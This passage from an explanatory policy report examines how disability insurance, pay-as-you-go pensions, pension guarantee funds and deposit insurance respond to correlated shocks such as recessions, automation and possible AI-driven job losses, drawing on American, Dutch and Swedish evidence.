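Employers also had a new reason to avoid hiring people with health problems, or to hire them only on temporary contracts, because a common fund paid temporary workers' disability benefits. Workers in temporary and flexible jobs received 42 percent of new awards in 2007 and 55 percent in 2011.

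Pension changes can also cause spillover. In February 2026, Dutch unions and economists warned that the incoming government's plan to raise the retirement age could put many more older manual workers on disability benefits (Dutch News, *Postponing retirement age “will hit manual workers hardest”*, 2026).

### Why American claims fell after 2013

The share of Americans aged 18 to 66 on disability insurance fell from about 4.2 percent in 2013 to 3.3 percent in 2024, according to NBER's *Accounting for the Rise and Fall of Disability Insurance Enrollment* (2026). Autor and Duggan had projected a further 40 percent rise from the 2001 level. Enrolment kept rising for about a decade, then began to fall.

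*Explaining the Historical Rise and Recent Decline in Social Security Disability Insurance* (Deshpande, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the fall to fewer applications, based on a 10 percent sample of Social Security records. Applications fell especially among men with low to middling skills, whose earnings rose substantially between 2010 and 2019. The paper estimates that better job opportunities for less-skilled men explain 57 percent of the decline in applications. Many of those who would otherwise have applied had moderate to severe conditions and had worked recently. This supports the account of the recession from the opposite direction, since people with serious impairments stayed at work when they could find suitable jobs.

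Jobs explain only part of the fall in enrolment between 2010 and 2019, and lower approval rates account for 19 to 31 percent of it. Approval rates fell mainly among younger women. Deshpande and colleagues attribute this to the retraining of appeal judges, who became stricter about conditions that are hard to verify, such as mental illness. Applications from older women did not decline.

### Fewer claims where robots arrived

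Automation does not always push people onto disability benefits. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (Altindag, Taha and colleagues, 2026) compared changes in applications between 2004 and 2016 across 557 American commuting zones, which are areas where most residents also work. It found that applications grew less where factories installed more robots.

A growing car plant might buy robots and hire people at the same time, so a simple comparison could mislead. Altindag and colleagues therefore used an instrument, a variable that predicts how many robots an area gets but should affect disability claims only through those robots. They measured how quickly each European industry adopted robots between 1994 and 2004, then weighted these figures by each industry's share of local American employment in 1970. An area with many car workers in 1970 has a high predicted number of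 robots, however well its own factories did later.

Each additional robot per 1,000 workers reduced disability applications by about 8 per 100,000 working-age residents, or roughly three-quarters of one percent. The reduction was largest among people aged 55 to 64, at 13 per 100,000. Across all the areas, that meant about 35,000 fewer applications a year. Each year's reduction avoided an estimated $3.4 billion in disability and health benefits, with a margin of error from $1.1 billion to $5.7 billion.

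Altindag and colleagues suggest that robots took over strenuous and dangerous tasks, so fewer workers developed disabling conditions, and that older workers in areas with more robots were more likely to keep their jobs. Each additional robot per 1,000 workers raised the share of 55- to 64-year-olds in work by 0.28 percentage points. Total employment did not fall relative to population, so there was no broad loss of jobs to drive people onto benefits. Some displaced workers may still have moved away, which would have reduced both joblessness and benefit applications in the areas they left.

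The result depends heavily on car manufacturing, which installed 81 percent of new American industrial robots in the period and supplies most of the variation behind the estimate. The result held up in several checks that accounted for booms and slumps in the industry. Applications also fell in areas where more jobs were routine, a separate measure of exposure to automation.

The result also depends on the period studied. In the areas most exposed to robots, employment fell between 2004 and 2007 and rose after 2010. Applications show a clear decline only if the comparison ends in 2015 or later. Altindag and colleagues accept that earlier periods with more displacement might show a different relationship. They also cite Di Giacomo and Lerch, who found that some workers who left employment after robots arrived did receive disability benefits.

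Automation can therefore reduce disability claims if it makes work less damaging and leaves people employed. The studies of recessions, coal and imports suggest that claims rise when people with impairments lose jobs they cannot replace, whatever caused the loss.

### Office workers displaced by AI

Office workers with impairments also depend on having a suitable job. An accountant with multiple sclerosis who can work from home may find nothing comparable if software takes over her tasks, and any disability award would probably still last a long time. But office work usually does less physical damage than mining or factory work, so fewer of the people displaced by AI would have a qualifying condition. AI would also remove less physical strain than robots did, so it is unlikely to reduce claims by preventing injuries.

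Mental illness could account for more of the claims. In the Netherlands its share of new disability awards rose from 29.7 percent in 1998 to 38.5 percent in 2012. NL Times' *Increasing number of young women unable to work* (2025) reports that more women under 40 are on disability benefits because of mental health problems. The Dutch benefits agency expects new awards to rise from 71,300 in 2025 to 80,900 in 2026, and Schreuder, Verdenius and de Vries (2026), in *Volumeontwikkelingen voorjaar 2026*, think an increase in mental complaints is probably one reason. They say 3,900 of the extra awards will be advance payments to people whose claims the agency later rejects. Dutch unemployment has been low, so job loss is unlikely to be the main cause of this increase, but the increase suggests that many claims can come from outside heavy manual work.

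American disability rules would probably exclude many displaced office workers, because they treat education and experience as evidence that a person can do other work. Benefits also replace a smaller share of high wages than of low ones, so a well-paid analyst has more reason to keep looking for a job. Younger claimants would be less likely to win an award but would cost more if they did. Altindag and colleagues estimate the value of an award, including health insurance, at about $350,000 for a 45-year-old and $115,000 for a 60-year-old.

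AI could also increase disability awards to people who never worked in an office. Between 2006 and 2012, American officials refused 24 percent of applications at the first decision because the applicant could do some other kind of work. For a roofer with a serious back injury, that may well mean a desk job. If AI eliminated enough desk jobs across the country, officials could no longer refuse some of these applicants on those grounds, and they would qualify.

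In the Netherlands, lower pay for desk jobs could have the same effect. Officials there measure disability by comparing a worker's old wage with the pay in jobs she could still do. A worker who earned €4,000 a month and could take a desk job at €2,800 has lost 30 percent of her earning capacity, which is too little to qualify for a benefit. If pay for that job fell to €2,500, her loss would be 37.5 percent and she would qualify, even though her health had not changed.

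If AI raised American unemployment by three percentage points for five years, and people responded as they did in the recession after 2007, roughly 335,000 more people would receive disability benefits. At the same cost per award as in that recession, their cash benefits would total about $45 billion. Office workers might claim less often, and new claims might slow once most workers with impairments in the affected jobs had already lost them. The disability fund has a reserve of $223 billion and could probably pay these benefits over the decade or more in which they fell due, provided that its income from wages held up.

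## When income and claims move together: pensions

A pay-as-you-go pension scheme, like disability insurance, depends on wages for its income. When people lose their jobs, the scheme collects less in contributions and pays out more in pensions, because some older workers claim early.

A scheme's yearly shortfall is its claims minus its income, so:

Variance of the shortfall = variance of claims + variance of income − 2 × covariance of claims and income

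Suppose claims and income each typically miss their forecasts by $10 billion. If the two errors are independent, the shortfall typically misses its forecast by about $14 billion. If claims are always high when income is low, the typical miss is $20 billion, so the scheme needs a reserve about 40 percent larger. The problem is worst for unemployment insurance, where a layoff removes a contributor and usually adds a claimant. Pensions are less exposed because most claims come from ageing rather than the job market.

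### The rate that balances a pay-as-you-go scheme

Contributions equal the contribution rate times the number of workers times their average wage. Spending equals the number of pensioners times the average pension. If the scheme has no reserve to draw on, the two must match, which gives:

Contribution rate = (pensioners ÷ workers) × (average pension ÷ average wage)

For 2026 the Social Security Administration expects 71 million beneficiaries, 185 million covered workers and a cost of 15.37 percent of taxable pay. The ratio of beneficiaries to workers is therefore 0.384, and the average benefit must be about 40 percent of the average taxable wage. These figures include disability benefits. The programme's income, excluding interest, is 12.91 percent of taxable pay, and the reserve covers most of the difference.

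Now suppose that 5 percent of workers lose their jobs. They earned the average wage, and one million of them are old enough to claim a pension at 62. Claiming at that age reduces a pension to 70 percent of the full amount for anyone born in 1960 or later.

| | Workers (million) | Pensioners (million) | Required contribution rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the job losses | 185 | 71 | 15.37% |
| 5 percent of workers lose their jobs | 175.75 | 71 | 16.18% |
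| One million of them also retire early | 175.75 | 72 | 16.34% |

The lost contributions hurt the programme's finances about five times as much as the early pensions do. If tax rates stayed the same, the programme's yearly deficit would grow by about a third.

Early claims also cost less in the long run than at first. Someone who claims at 62 receives five extra years of payments but a smaller pension for life, and by her late seventies the scheme has recovered the money, though not the contributions she would have paid if she had kept working.

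Governments have sometimes encouraged early retirement to free up jobs. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, note that this was one motive for creating Social Security in the 1930s, and they list encouraging early retirement as an option if AI causes a permanent shortage of jobs. This would cost the pension scheme money even if an unemployed worker filled every job a retiree left. If a million people retired, the number of contributors would stay the same, but the scheme would have a million more pensions to pay.

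The result also depends on who loses work. *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger 2026) estimates that AI could displace 10 to 15 percent of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years, with highly paid workers hit hardest. If the displaced 5 percent had earned one and a half times the average taxable wage, the required rate would reach 16.6 percent before anyone retired early. The cap on taxable earnings limits this effect. A lawyer earning $400,000 pays the same Social Security tax as one earning $184,500, so the programme loses the same amount when either is out of work.

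### Risks that a larger pool cannot remove

How long one person will live is very uncertain, but pooling many people makes the average predictable. Suppose that people live 20 years on average after they retire, with a standard deviation of nine years. In a pool of 10,000 people whose lifespans are independent, the standard deviation of the average is only about a month. But a medical advance that gave everyone an extra year would raise the cost of their pensions by 5 percent, however large the pool.

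Forecasters disagree about that common part even for the whole American population. *Social Security's Financial Outlook* (Munnell 2026) compares three official projections of life expectancy at birth in 2056: 81.8 years from Social Security's trustees, 82.3 from the Congressional Budget Office and 83.8 from the Census Bureau. AI could add to the uncertainty. Brookings describes a simulation in which AI improves health and people live longer, which increases spending on the elderly.

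A general fall in wages also affects every contributor at once. In the United States, pensions already in payment rise with prices and do not fall with wages, so a wage slump raises the second ratio in the identity. A stock market crash does little direct harm to a pay-as-you-go scheme, but it reduces the assets of every funded plan at the same time. Workers in defined-contribution plans bear that loss themselves, and those about to retire have little time to recover.

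### Social Security after 2008

Social Security's payroll tax income fell from about $672 billion in 2008 to $637 billion in 2010, while its spending rose from $625 billion to $713 billion. Part of the extra spending came from a 5.8 percent benefit increase at the start of 2009, which compensated for the previous year's inflation. New retirement awards also rose, from 2.3 million in 2008 to 2.7 million in 2009. Some of that rise came from the first baby boomers, who had turned 62 in 2008, but job loss probably also led many people to claim sooner than they had planned. The Roosevelt Institute (2026) lists early claiming by older unemployed workers among the ways that recessions damage the programme's finances.

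The programme still paid every pension in full, because it had a reserve of about $2.4 trillion. Congress also cut workers' payroll tax by two percentage points in 2011 and 2012 to support the economy, and replaced the lost tax with more than $200 billion from general revenue. The identity implies a higher rate in a slump, but the reserve and the transfers from general revenue let Congress lower it.

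Some of the recession's damage lasted. Before the recession, the trustees expected the programme's costs to exceed its tax income from 2017, but they have done so since 2010. Munnell breaks down the change in the 75-year deficit since 1983 and attributes 0.9 percentage points of taxable payroll to worse economic data and assumptions, mainly slower productivity growth and the recession. The passage of time accounts for more, 2.5 points, because each annual report drops a fairly good year from the projection and adds a bad one at the far end.

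The recession may also have reduced the number of future contributors. American fertility fell faster afterward, and the rebound that many forecasters expected never came. The rate is now 1.59 children per woman. Other rich countries have seen similar declines, so the recession may not be the cause.

### Sweden's automatic brake

Sweden fixes the contribution rate and lets pensions adjust. It credits contributions worth 16 percent of pensionable pay to each worker's "notional" account, which records what she is owed but holds no money, because her contributions pay current pensioners. The account normally grows in line with average incomes. When she retires, the pensions agency converts the balance into a yearly pension using a divisor that rises with life expectancy, so each generation bears the cost of its own longer life.

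Because the accounts follow the average income per person, they keep growing if the number of workers falls. Sweden therefore added a second rule, which uses a balance ratio:

Balance ratio = (value of future contributions + buffer fund) ÷ pensions owed

The agency values future contributions by multiplying a year's contributions by the average time between paying in a krona and drawing it out as a pension, which is roughly 30 years. The buffer fund is a reserve of shares and bonds. If the ratio falls below 1, accounts and pensions grow more slowly than average incomes, or shrink, until the scheme is back in balance. Later they can grow faster than incomes until they catch up.

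Suppose yearly contributions are 300 billion kronor, the buffer fund holds 1,500 billion and the scheme owes 10,000 billion. The ratio is (9,000 + 1,500) ÷ 10,000, or 1.05. A recession then reduces contributions by 5 percent and the buffer fund by 20 percent. The ratio falls to 0.975, and under the original rule pensions would be 2.5 percent lower than otherwise. Most of the fall comes from the lost contributions, and the rest comes from the buffer fund's losses.

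Settergren, who developed the mechanism, accepted in *Financial and Inter-generational Balance?* (2003) that a fixed contribution rate makes the value of pensions uncertain. The ratio fell below 1 at the end of 2008, during the financial crisis, and the income-related pension fell by 3.0 percent in 2010 and 4.3 percent in 2011. The pension rose in the next two years, then fell by 2.7 percent in 2014.

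Politicians softened the cuts before the first one took effect. In 2009 parliament changed the calculation to use a three-year average of the buffer fund instead of its year-end value. This raised the ratio for 2008 from about 0.967 to 0.983 and moved part of the cut to later years. The government also lowered income tax for pensioners, so taxpayers in general bore some of the loss. A reform in force since 2017 applies only a third of any shortfall in a single year. In the example above, the first year's reduction would be about 0.8 percent.

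The mechanism kept the scheme solvent without a higher contribution rate or an emergency law. The Swedish Pensions Agency's *Orange Report* put the scheme's assets at about 8 percent above its liabilities at the end of 2019 and warned that the coming slump could reduce employment enough to activate the brake, but the slump did not activate it. The softer rules suit a temporary shock. If employment fell permanently, they would spread the same loss over more years, and people who had not yet retired would bear more of it.

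### When many employers fail together

A pension guarantee fund insures workers' pensions against the failure of their employer. America's Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation faces a claim only when a company fails and its plan is short of money, and the same slump can cause both. After 2000, share prices fell and reduced the plans' assets, while lower interest rates raised the estimated cost of the pensions they owed. Steelmakers and airlines then went bankrupt in quick succession. Bethlehem Steel left the corporation with a shortfall of about $3.7 billion, and United Airlines left one of about $7 billion.

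The corporation's programme for single-employer plans went from a surplus of $9.7 billion in 2000 to a deficit of $23.3 billion in 2004. By then, steel and airlines had accounted for more than 70 percent of its claims by value, although they employed fewer than 5 percent of the workers it insured. The programme never ran out of cash, because it owed these pensions over several decades and could draw on the failed plans' assets. That gave Congress time to raise premiums and markets time to recover. In September 2024 the programme had a surplus of $54.1 billion.

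A separate programme covers multi-employer plans, which many companies in one industry share, often in trucking, construction or mining. When one company goes bankrupt, the others become responsible for its former workers' pensions. This works well if failures are independent, but in a declining industry each failure weakens the remaining companies, and employers have good reason not to join.

By 2019 the multi-employer programme had a deficit of $65.2 billion and premium income of only about $0.3 billion a year. The corporation expected the programme to run out of money in 2026, after which it could have paid only a small fraction of the benefits it guaranteed. Those benefits were already low, at no more than $12,870 a year for someone with 30 years of service.

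In March 2021 Congress agreed to give the weakest plans enough money from general revenue to pay full benefits until 2051, which they do not have to repay. The Congressional Budget Office expected this to cost $86 billion. The largest grant, about $36 billion, went to a plan that had more than 350,000 participants and covered truck drivers and other Teamsters union members. By September 2024 the multi-employer programme had a surplus of $2.1 billion.

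The rescue grants protected pensions well above the insurance's guaranteed maximum, even though the government had no legal duty to cover the corporation's debts. Workers whose single-employer plans had failed in the steel and airline bankruptcies received no such help, and some permanently lost part of their pensions.

### Social Security's projections and AI

The trustees project that the retirement fund's reserve will run out in late 2032. The fund's income would then cover 78 percent of scheduled benefits, falling to 62 percent by 2100. Munnell reports that the pension of a typical worker who retires at 65 would drop at once from about 36 to 29 percent of earlier earnings. If Congress merged the retirement and disability funds, the combined reserve would last until the third quarter of 2034, and income would then cover 83 percent of benefits, according to the American Academy of Actuaries'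 *Highlights from the 2026 Social Security Trustees Report* (2026).

The 75-year deficit is 4.42 percent of taxable payroll, up from 3.82 percent a year earlier. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Social Security Outlook, June 2026* (2026) gives a similar independent estimate, with a deficit of 4.65 percent and a retirement fund that lasts until February 2033.

A loss of 5 percent of payroll from 2027 would cost the retirement fund about $57 billion a year at today's wages. By a rough calculation, that would exhaust the reserve less than a year sooner, because ageing has already brought that date so close. The effect would be bigger once the reserve was gone, when the same loss would almost immediately reduce the share of benefits the fund could pay from 78 to about 74 percent. American pensions would then respond to a slump much as Swedish ones do, but without the smoothing.

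None of the official projections includes a large AI shock. Munnell reports that Social Security's actuaries think it is too early to know how AI will affect productivity. The trustees nevertheless raised their assumption for productivity growth between 2025 and 2035 by 0.05 percentage points a year, which she finds unpersuasive. According to Dynan and colleagues, the Congressional Budget Office estimates that AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth outside farming and government over the next decade.

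Even in the Social Security trustees' pessimistic scenario, unemployment peaks at 6.6 percent in 2028, well below the 10 percent reached in 2009. The Social Security Administration says complete economic cycles have little effect on its long-range estimates. That is reasonable for recessions that end, but it would not hold for lasting job losses.

Higher productivity would help the programme only slightly. In *The Long-Term Outlook for Social Security*, Shin (2025) modelled wages that grow an extra 0.1 percentage points a year, phased in over 20 years. This is like assuming future gains from generative AI more than twice as large as those already in the model. Average wages end up 7 percent higher by 2100, but the 75-year deficit shrinks only from 4.20 to 4.05 percent of payroll, and the reserve still runs out in 2034. The effect is small because a new retiree's starting pension rises with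 average wages. Faster wage growth therefore lowers the second ratio in the identity only for people who have already retired, since their pensions follow prices.

Displacement has a different effect because the index that sets starting pensions averages wages only over people who earn them. A worker who stops working altogether does not lower the index, so contributions fall but the pensions of people still working do not. Displaced workers may eventually receive less, because years without earnings reduce a person's own pension. Dynan and colleagues note that a change to the benefit formula could prevent this.

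Wages can also shrink as a share of the economy without anyone losing a job. Pay and self-employment income averaged 62.1 percent of American GDP from 1969 to 2019 but made up only 58.0 percent in 2025. The trustees assume the share will recover to 61.2 percent by 2035, or to 60.5 percent even in their pessimistic scenario. If it stayed at 58.0 percent, earnings in 2035 would be about 5 percent lower than the trustees expect, which would cost the programme about as much as the job losses in the earlier example.

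ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, regards a collapse in labour's share as close to implausible because the share stayed mostly between 57 and 64 percent from the 1950s to 2023, despite computers and the internet. That is good evidence against assuming a collapse. But the trustees expect the share to recover, so it would fall short of their expectations even if it only stayed near the bottom of its historical range.

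The payroll tax also misses pay above the taxable cap. According to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Social Security and the Vanishing Paycheck*, the tax reached about 90 percent of covered earnings in 1983 and 83 percent in 2020. The share had effectively stopped falling by 2000, according to the actuaries' memo, the Social Security Administration's *The Long-Range Economic Assumptions for the 2026 Trustees Report* (2026). AI could restart the decline by raising pay mostly at the top. A raise from $300,000 to $336,000 adds nothing to a worker's taxable earnings beyond the usual yearly increase in the cap, but it raises the average wage and therefore other people's starting pensions.

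The government as a whole could become richer while its pension scheme became poorer. In the most extreme scenario in *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy*, by Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, productivity grows an extra percentage point a year, the number of workers falls by 6 percent and owners of capital receive all the additional income. By the identity, 6 percent fewer workers would raise the required contribution rate by about one percentage point. Yet after 30 years federal debt would be lower by 49 percent of GDP than without the AI shock. This estimate assumes that machines fully replace the lost labour, and it leaves out any new spending on displaced workers. Social Security would have no automatic claim on the gain, so Congress would need to pass a law to transfer the money to it or to tax capital to fund it.

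### Funded pensions as a hedge

A funded pension that holds shares may gain from the same change that hurts a pay-as-you-go scheme. If companies replace workers with cheaper AI and keep the savings, profits and share prices rise as wages fall. AI-related companies accounted for about half of the rise during 2026 in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, according to newspaper reporting cited by Harvard Griffin GSAS.

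This hedge mostly protects people who already own a lot of shares. Suppose share prices rise by 40 percent and two workers each lose a job that paid $80,000. A 60-year-old with $300,000 in shares gains $120,000, or a year and a half's pay. A 30-year-old with $20,000 gains $8,000, or about five weeks' pay. She can also no longer contribute, and if she finds work later, she will have to buy shares at prices that already reflect the expected profits.

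Private retirement savings belong mainly to people who are already well off, so many Americans have no hedge. If a defined-benefit plan's investments do well, its members' pensions are safer, but most of the surplus benefits the employer. Social Security holds its reserve entirely in Treasury securities. Sweden's buffer fund holds shares, so higher profits would replace some of the contributions lost if wages fell.

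The hedge also depends on the kind of shock. In 2008 jobs and share prices fell together, so people who lost their jobs had no investment gains to offset their lost wages. AI could produce a similar result if competition drove its price down to what it costs to run. *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026) describes a case in which cheap AI services undercut many existing companies and leave little profit for anyone. Consumers would gain from lower prices, but a pension fund that owned those companies would lose money at the same time as its members lost their wages.

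## Failures that come together: deposit insurance

Deposit insurance protects households' savings, but its members are banks, so a worker who loses her job makes no claim on it. Her job loss costs the insurer money only if she and many other borrowers stop repaying their loans and the losses use up their bank's capital, the part of its funding that belongs to shareholders. Job losses therefore affect deposit insurance less directly than they affect unemployment, disability or pension schemes. But bank failures have come in waves since the early 19th century, and several waves emptied insurance funds.

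### Common shocks and contagion

Bank failures cluster in two ways. A common shock lowers the value of many banks' assets at once, as when a fall in crop prices leaves farmers across a region unable to repay their loans. Contagion occurs when one bank's failure frightens depositors at other banks into withdrawing their money. A bank keeps only part of its deposits in cash, so it may have to sell loans cheaply to pay everyone who asks.

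*Bank Failures* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) uses a simple model to separate failures caused by loan losses from failures caused by runs. Suppose a bank has $90 million of deposits and $10 million of capital, and holds $10 million in cash and $90 million in loans. If the loans turn out to be worth less than $80 million, the bank cannot repay its depositors, whether or not they rush to withdraw. If selling the loans in a hurry would lose a tenth of their value, a run could also cause the bank to fail when the loans are worth between $80 million and about $89 million. Above that, the bank could repay everyone even after a hurried sale.

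Deposit insurance gives insured depositors little reason to run, which protects banks in the middle range. It doesn't help a bank whose loans are worth $70 million, and the insurer has to cover much of that bank's shortfall. The history of American bank failures suggests the second case is more common. Correia and colleagues find that failing banks almost always had weak finances beforehand, whether or not there was a run. Historically, creditors of failed banks recovered only about 75 percent of what they were owed, so most of those banks were probably already insolvent, unless closing them destroyed a great deal of value. Strong banks usually survived runs by borrowing from other banks, raising capital or suspending withdrawals. Runs may matter more in the most severe crises, but the greatest danger to an insurer is a common shock.

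### A portfolio of banks

A deposit insurer is in a similar position to a lender with thousands of loans, because each bank has a small chance of failing and costing it money. Kuritzkes, Schuermann and Weiner (2005), in *Deposit Insurance and Risk Management of the U.S. Banking System*, estimate the insurer's losses this way. They use a type of model in which a bank fails when the value of its assets falls below a critical level. In the standard version, the change in each bank's asset value has two parts:

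Change in asset value = √ρ × F + √(1 − ρ) × e

F is a factor that all banks share, such as the state of the economy, and e is the bank's own luck. Both follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and ρ is the correlation between any two banks' assets. If each bank has an average yearly chance p of failing, then in a large pool:

Share of banks that fail = Φ[(Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ × F) ÷ √(1 − ρ)]

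Here Φ(x) is the chance that a normal variable falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ reverses that calculation. Suppose there are 10,000 banks of equal size and p is 0.26 percent, roughly the average American failure rate from 1934 to 1997. An average of 26 banks fail each year whatever the correlation, but the bad years are very different:

| | Failures if banks are independent | Failures if ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
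| Middling year | 26 | 9 |
| Worst year in 100 | About 38 | About 250 |
| Worst year in 1,000 | About 43 | About 570 |

When bank failures depend on a shared factor, losses are below average in most years, so an insurer with only a decade or two of experience would probably underestimate its risk.

The insurer estimates its loss from each bank failure by multiplying the bank's assets by the share it expects to lose on them. Bennett (2001), in *Evaluating the Adequacy of the Deposit Insurance Fund*, did this for 9,990 American banks and savings institutions. In the model, each of the 20 largest was its own group, the rest were sorted into five groups by size, and failures within a group tended to move together. Across 50,000 simulated years, the expected loss was $1.35 billion a year, with a standard deviation of $3.97 billion. The country's two deposit insurance funds together held $40.6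 billion, but would have needed $55.1 billion to be as safe as a company with an A credit rating.

The size of the required fund depended heavily on the assumptions. It rose to $92.8 billion when Bennett applied the historical failure rate to every bank instead of using credit ratings for the largest ones. It was $80.9 billion with the loss rates of 1986 to 1989 and $36.9 billion with those of 1990 to 1998.

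Kuritzkes and colleagues estimated that the fund had a 99.85 percent chance of covering its losses in a given year, so losses would exceed it about once in 670 years. Under harsher assumptions, including higher correlations between banks, the chance fell to about 96 percent, or a shortfall once in 25 years. The fund's balance turned negative in 2009, four years after the paper appeared. That fits the second estimate much better, though one crisis is not enough to establish which was right.

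A deposit insurer's risk depends on the size of the banks as well as on how correlated their failures are. An earlier version of the paper, Kuritzkes, Schuermann and Weiner (2002), found that very large banks add disproportionately to this risk, because the failure of one can cost the insurer as much as many small failures. Unemployment insurance doesn't have this problem, since no single worker's claim is large enough to exhaust a fund.

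The FDIC has recommended against basing its target on a loss distribution because the distribution is so hard to determine. Its 2 percent target is based on past losses instead, as the ABA Banking Journal notes. This avoids guessing ρ but assumes that future crises will be no worse than earlier ones.

### Eight state funds and the farm slump

Between 1907 and 1917, eight American states, most of them dependent on farming, passed laws to insure deposits at state-chartered banks. According to the FDIC's *Antecedents of Federal Deposit Insurance*, average premiums ranged from about one-eighth of 1 percent of deposits a year in Kansas to two-thirds of 1 percent in Texas. No state explicitly guaranteed the deposits, so the insurance funds had no backstop.

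Farmers had borrowed heavily during the First World War, when crop prices and land values were rising. Wholesale commodity prices then fell by almost half between June 1920 and January 1922, and many farmers could not repay. Warburton (1959), in *Deposit Insurance in Eight States During the Period 1908-1930*, counted the failures that led to claims over the life of each fund:

| State | Most banks insured at one time | Failed banks with claims on the fund | Insured deposits in those banks ($ million) |
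|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma | 695 | 139 | 25.1 |
| Kansas | 714 | 119 | 21.2 |
| Texas | 990 | 138 | 25.5 |
| Nebraska | 1,009 | 317 | 61.8 |
| Mississippi | 306 | 64 | 14.8 |
| South Dakota | 566 | 242 | 48.4 |
| North Dakota | 723 | 340 | 24.3 |
| Washington | 116 | 1 | 8.5 |

Only the Texas fund met all its claims, and it became insolvent after most of its members left. In the other states, depositors permanently lost some of their insured money, 70 percent of it in the worst case. By early 1930 all eight funds had closed.

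Washington's deposit insurance fund closed in 1921 because one large member bank failed. That bank had $8.5 million of insured deposits. The fund's regular premium was 0.1 percent of total insured deposits, which never exceeded $80 million, so the premium raised at most $80,000 a year.

### Farm losses or reckless lending?

The obvious explanation for the other collapses is that the banks all depended on the same few crops. Another is that insurance encouraged reckless lending through moral hazard.

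Kansas provides a useful comparison because state banks there could choose whether to join the deposit insurance system. Wheelock (1991), in *Regulation and Bank Failures*, reports failure rates between 1920 and 1926 of 4.6 percent for insured banks, 2.3 percent for uninsured state banks and 0.8 percent for federally chartered national banks, which could not join. These rates look too low to cover all six years, since 119 of about 1,100 state banks failed, but the ranking is clear.

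Wheelock then compared failures across the state's 105 counties. Failure rates were higher where farmland had lost more of its value and where a larger share of banks had joined the insurance scheme. A fall in land values that was one standard deviation larger raised the failure rate by 0.42 standard deviations, and a one standard deviation increase in the share of insured banks raised it by 0.33. In the 82 counties with at least five state banks, the effect of insurance was clearer and the effect of land values was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

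Where membership was voluntary, risky banks may have been keener to join, which would be adverse selection rather than moral hazard. Calomiris and Jaremski (2016), in *Stealing Deposits*, deal with this partly by studying states where membership was compulsory. They compare insured banks with national banks in the same states and with banks in neighbouring states. Between 1907 and 1912, state banks' deposits grew 31 percent relative to national banks' deposits in the states that adopted insurance early, but only 2 percent in neighbouring states. Nebraska and South Dakota passed laws in 1909 that did not take effect, and deposits shifted there only after later laws put insurance into effect. This timing makes it less likely that some other change in those states caused the shift.

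Insured banks used the new deposits to lend more, held less cash and kept their capital close to the legal minimum. Deposits flowed most strongly to insured banks in the counties that gained most from wartime crop prices. Calomiris and Jaremski note that an earlier study by Aldunate found the same growth in deposits but no effect on risk-taking or failures. They suggest the difference may be due to its smaller sample, which covered only one year before and one year after each law.

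Both causes probably mattered. Few Kansas banks failed between 1909 and 1920, although many had insurance, so the later failures would not have happened without the fall in prices. But far fewer national banks failed in the same slump. Their stricter supervision must explain some of that difference, yet the evidence on deposits and lending suggests that insurance also led state banks to bet more heavily on crop prices.

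Moral hazard can therefore make losses more correlated as well as larger. Chari (2014), in *Too Correlated to Fail*, gives a deliberately extreme example in which banks can buy mortgages in New York, Florida or both. If one state's housing market collapses, 30 percent of its mortgages default, compared with 10 percent in the other state. The government rescues banks only if more than 25 percent of all mortgages default. Banks that split their money between the states never see more than 20 percent default, so they are never rescued. But if every other bank buys only New York mortgages, the last bank should do the same. If New York collapsed, the government would rescue every bank, and if Florida collapsed, the last bank would have fewer defaults than if it had diversified. The promise of a rescue can thus make a common shock more likely to threaten all banks together.

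### Three later crises

The Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation insured savings and loan associations, which specialised in home mortgages. Most had lent for decades at fixed interest rates. When rates rose steeply around 1980, they had to pay depositors more than their old mortgages earned. The shock hit nearly all of them because they were in the same business.

The insurer could not afford to close every insolvent association, and regulators let many stay open. The owners of these associations had little left to lose, and some gambled on property loans. By the end of 1986 the insurer was itself insolvent, and Congress abolished it in 1989. Kaufman (2004) puts the cost to taxpayers at some $150 billion, but that is closer to the total cost. Timothy Curry and Lynn Shibut of the FDIC calculated in 2000 that taxpayers paid about $124 billion and the industry about $29 billion.

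The FDIC's own fund held $52.4 billion at the end of 2007. Bank failures rose substantially from 2008, and by the end of 2009 the balance was minus $20.9 billion (Getter 2010, *Loss Exposure and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation*). The FDIC had already subtracted $44 billion for losses it expected from future failures, so it still had cash, but not enough to be sure of closing all the banks that were about to fail.

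The FDIC raised about $46 billion by making banks pay three years of premiums in advance, instead of borrowing from the Treasury. Banks could spread the expense over those three years in their accounts, so the payment did not immediately reduce their capital. For the same reason, the payment gave the fund cash without improving the fund's balance, which became positive again only in 2011.

Almost 500 banks failed between 2008 and 2013, which cost the deposit insurance fund about $73 billion. The fund held more than twice that at the end of 2025, but insured deposits had also doubled since 2009. A crisis that cost the same share of insured deposits would now cost nearly $150 billion, almost the whole fund, not counting the premiums banks would pay in the meantime.

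The bank failures of 2023 combined a common shock with contagion. Rising interest rates had reduced the value of bonds held by many banks, including Silicon Valley Bank. Its customers were mostly technology companies and their investors, and about 90% of its deposits were above the insurance limit. Customers withdrew $42 billion on March 9, and regulators closed the bank the next day. Signature Bank in New York then suffered a run and failed on March 12.

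That evening the government decided to cover all deposits at both banks, using a legal exception for cases that threaten the whole financial system. The FDIC estimated that protecting the uninsured depositors cost about $16 billion, and it recovered the money through a special levy, mostly on large banks. The decision helped stop the runs, though First Republic Bank still failed in May. The decision also gave large depositors at other banks a reason to expect the same treatment.

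### Powers that unemployment funds lack

A deposit insurer can reduce its losses before a bank fails. Examiners inspect banks' loans, and regulators can order a weak bank to raise capital or close it before its capital runs out. The FDIC (2023) argues that small depositors cannot reasonably do these checks themselves. A state unemployment fund can charge a firm more after it lays people off, but it has no power to make the firm safer beforehand.

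Indiana shows how valuable supervision can be. From 1834 its banks had to guarantee one another's debts, and a board made up mostly of their representatives could close any of them. No member bank failed in the scheme's 30 years. In the eight state schemes of 1908 to 1930, by contrast, examiners were often overworked and underfunded, and in Oklahoma the bank commissioner's office became corrupt.

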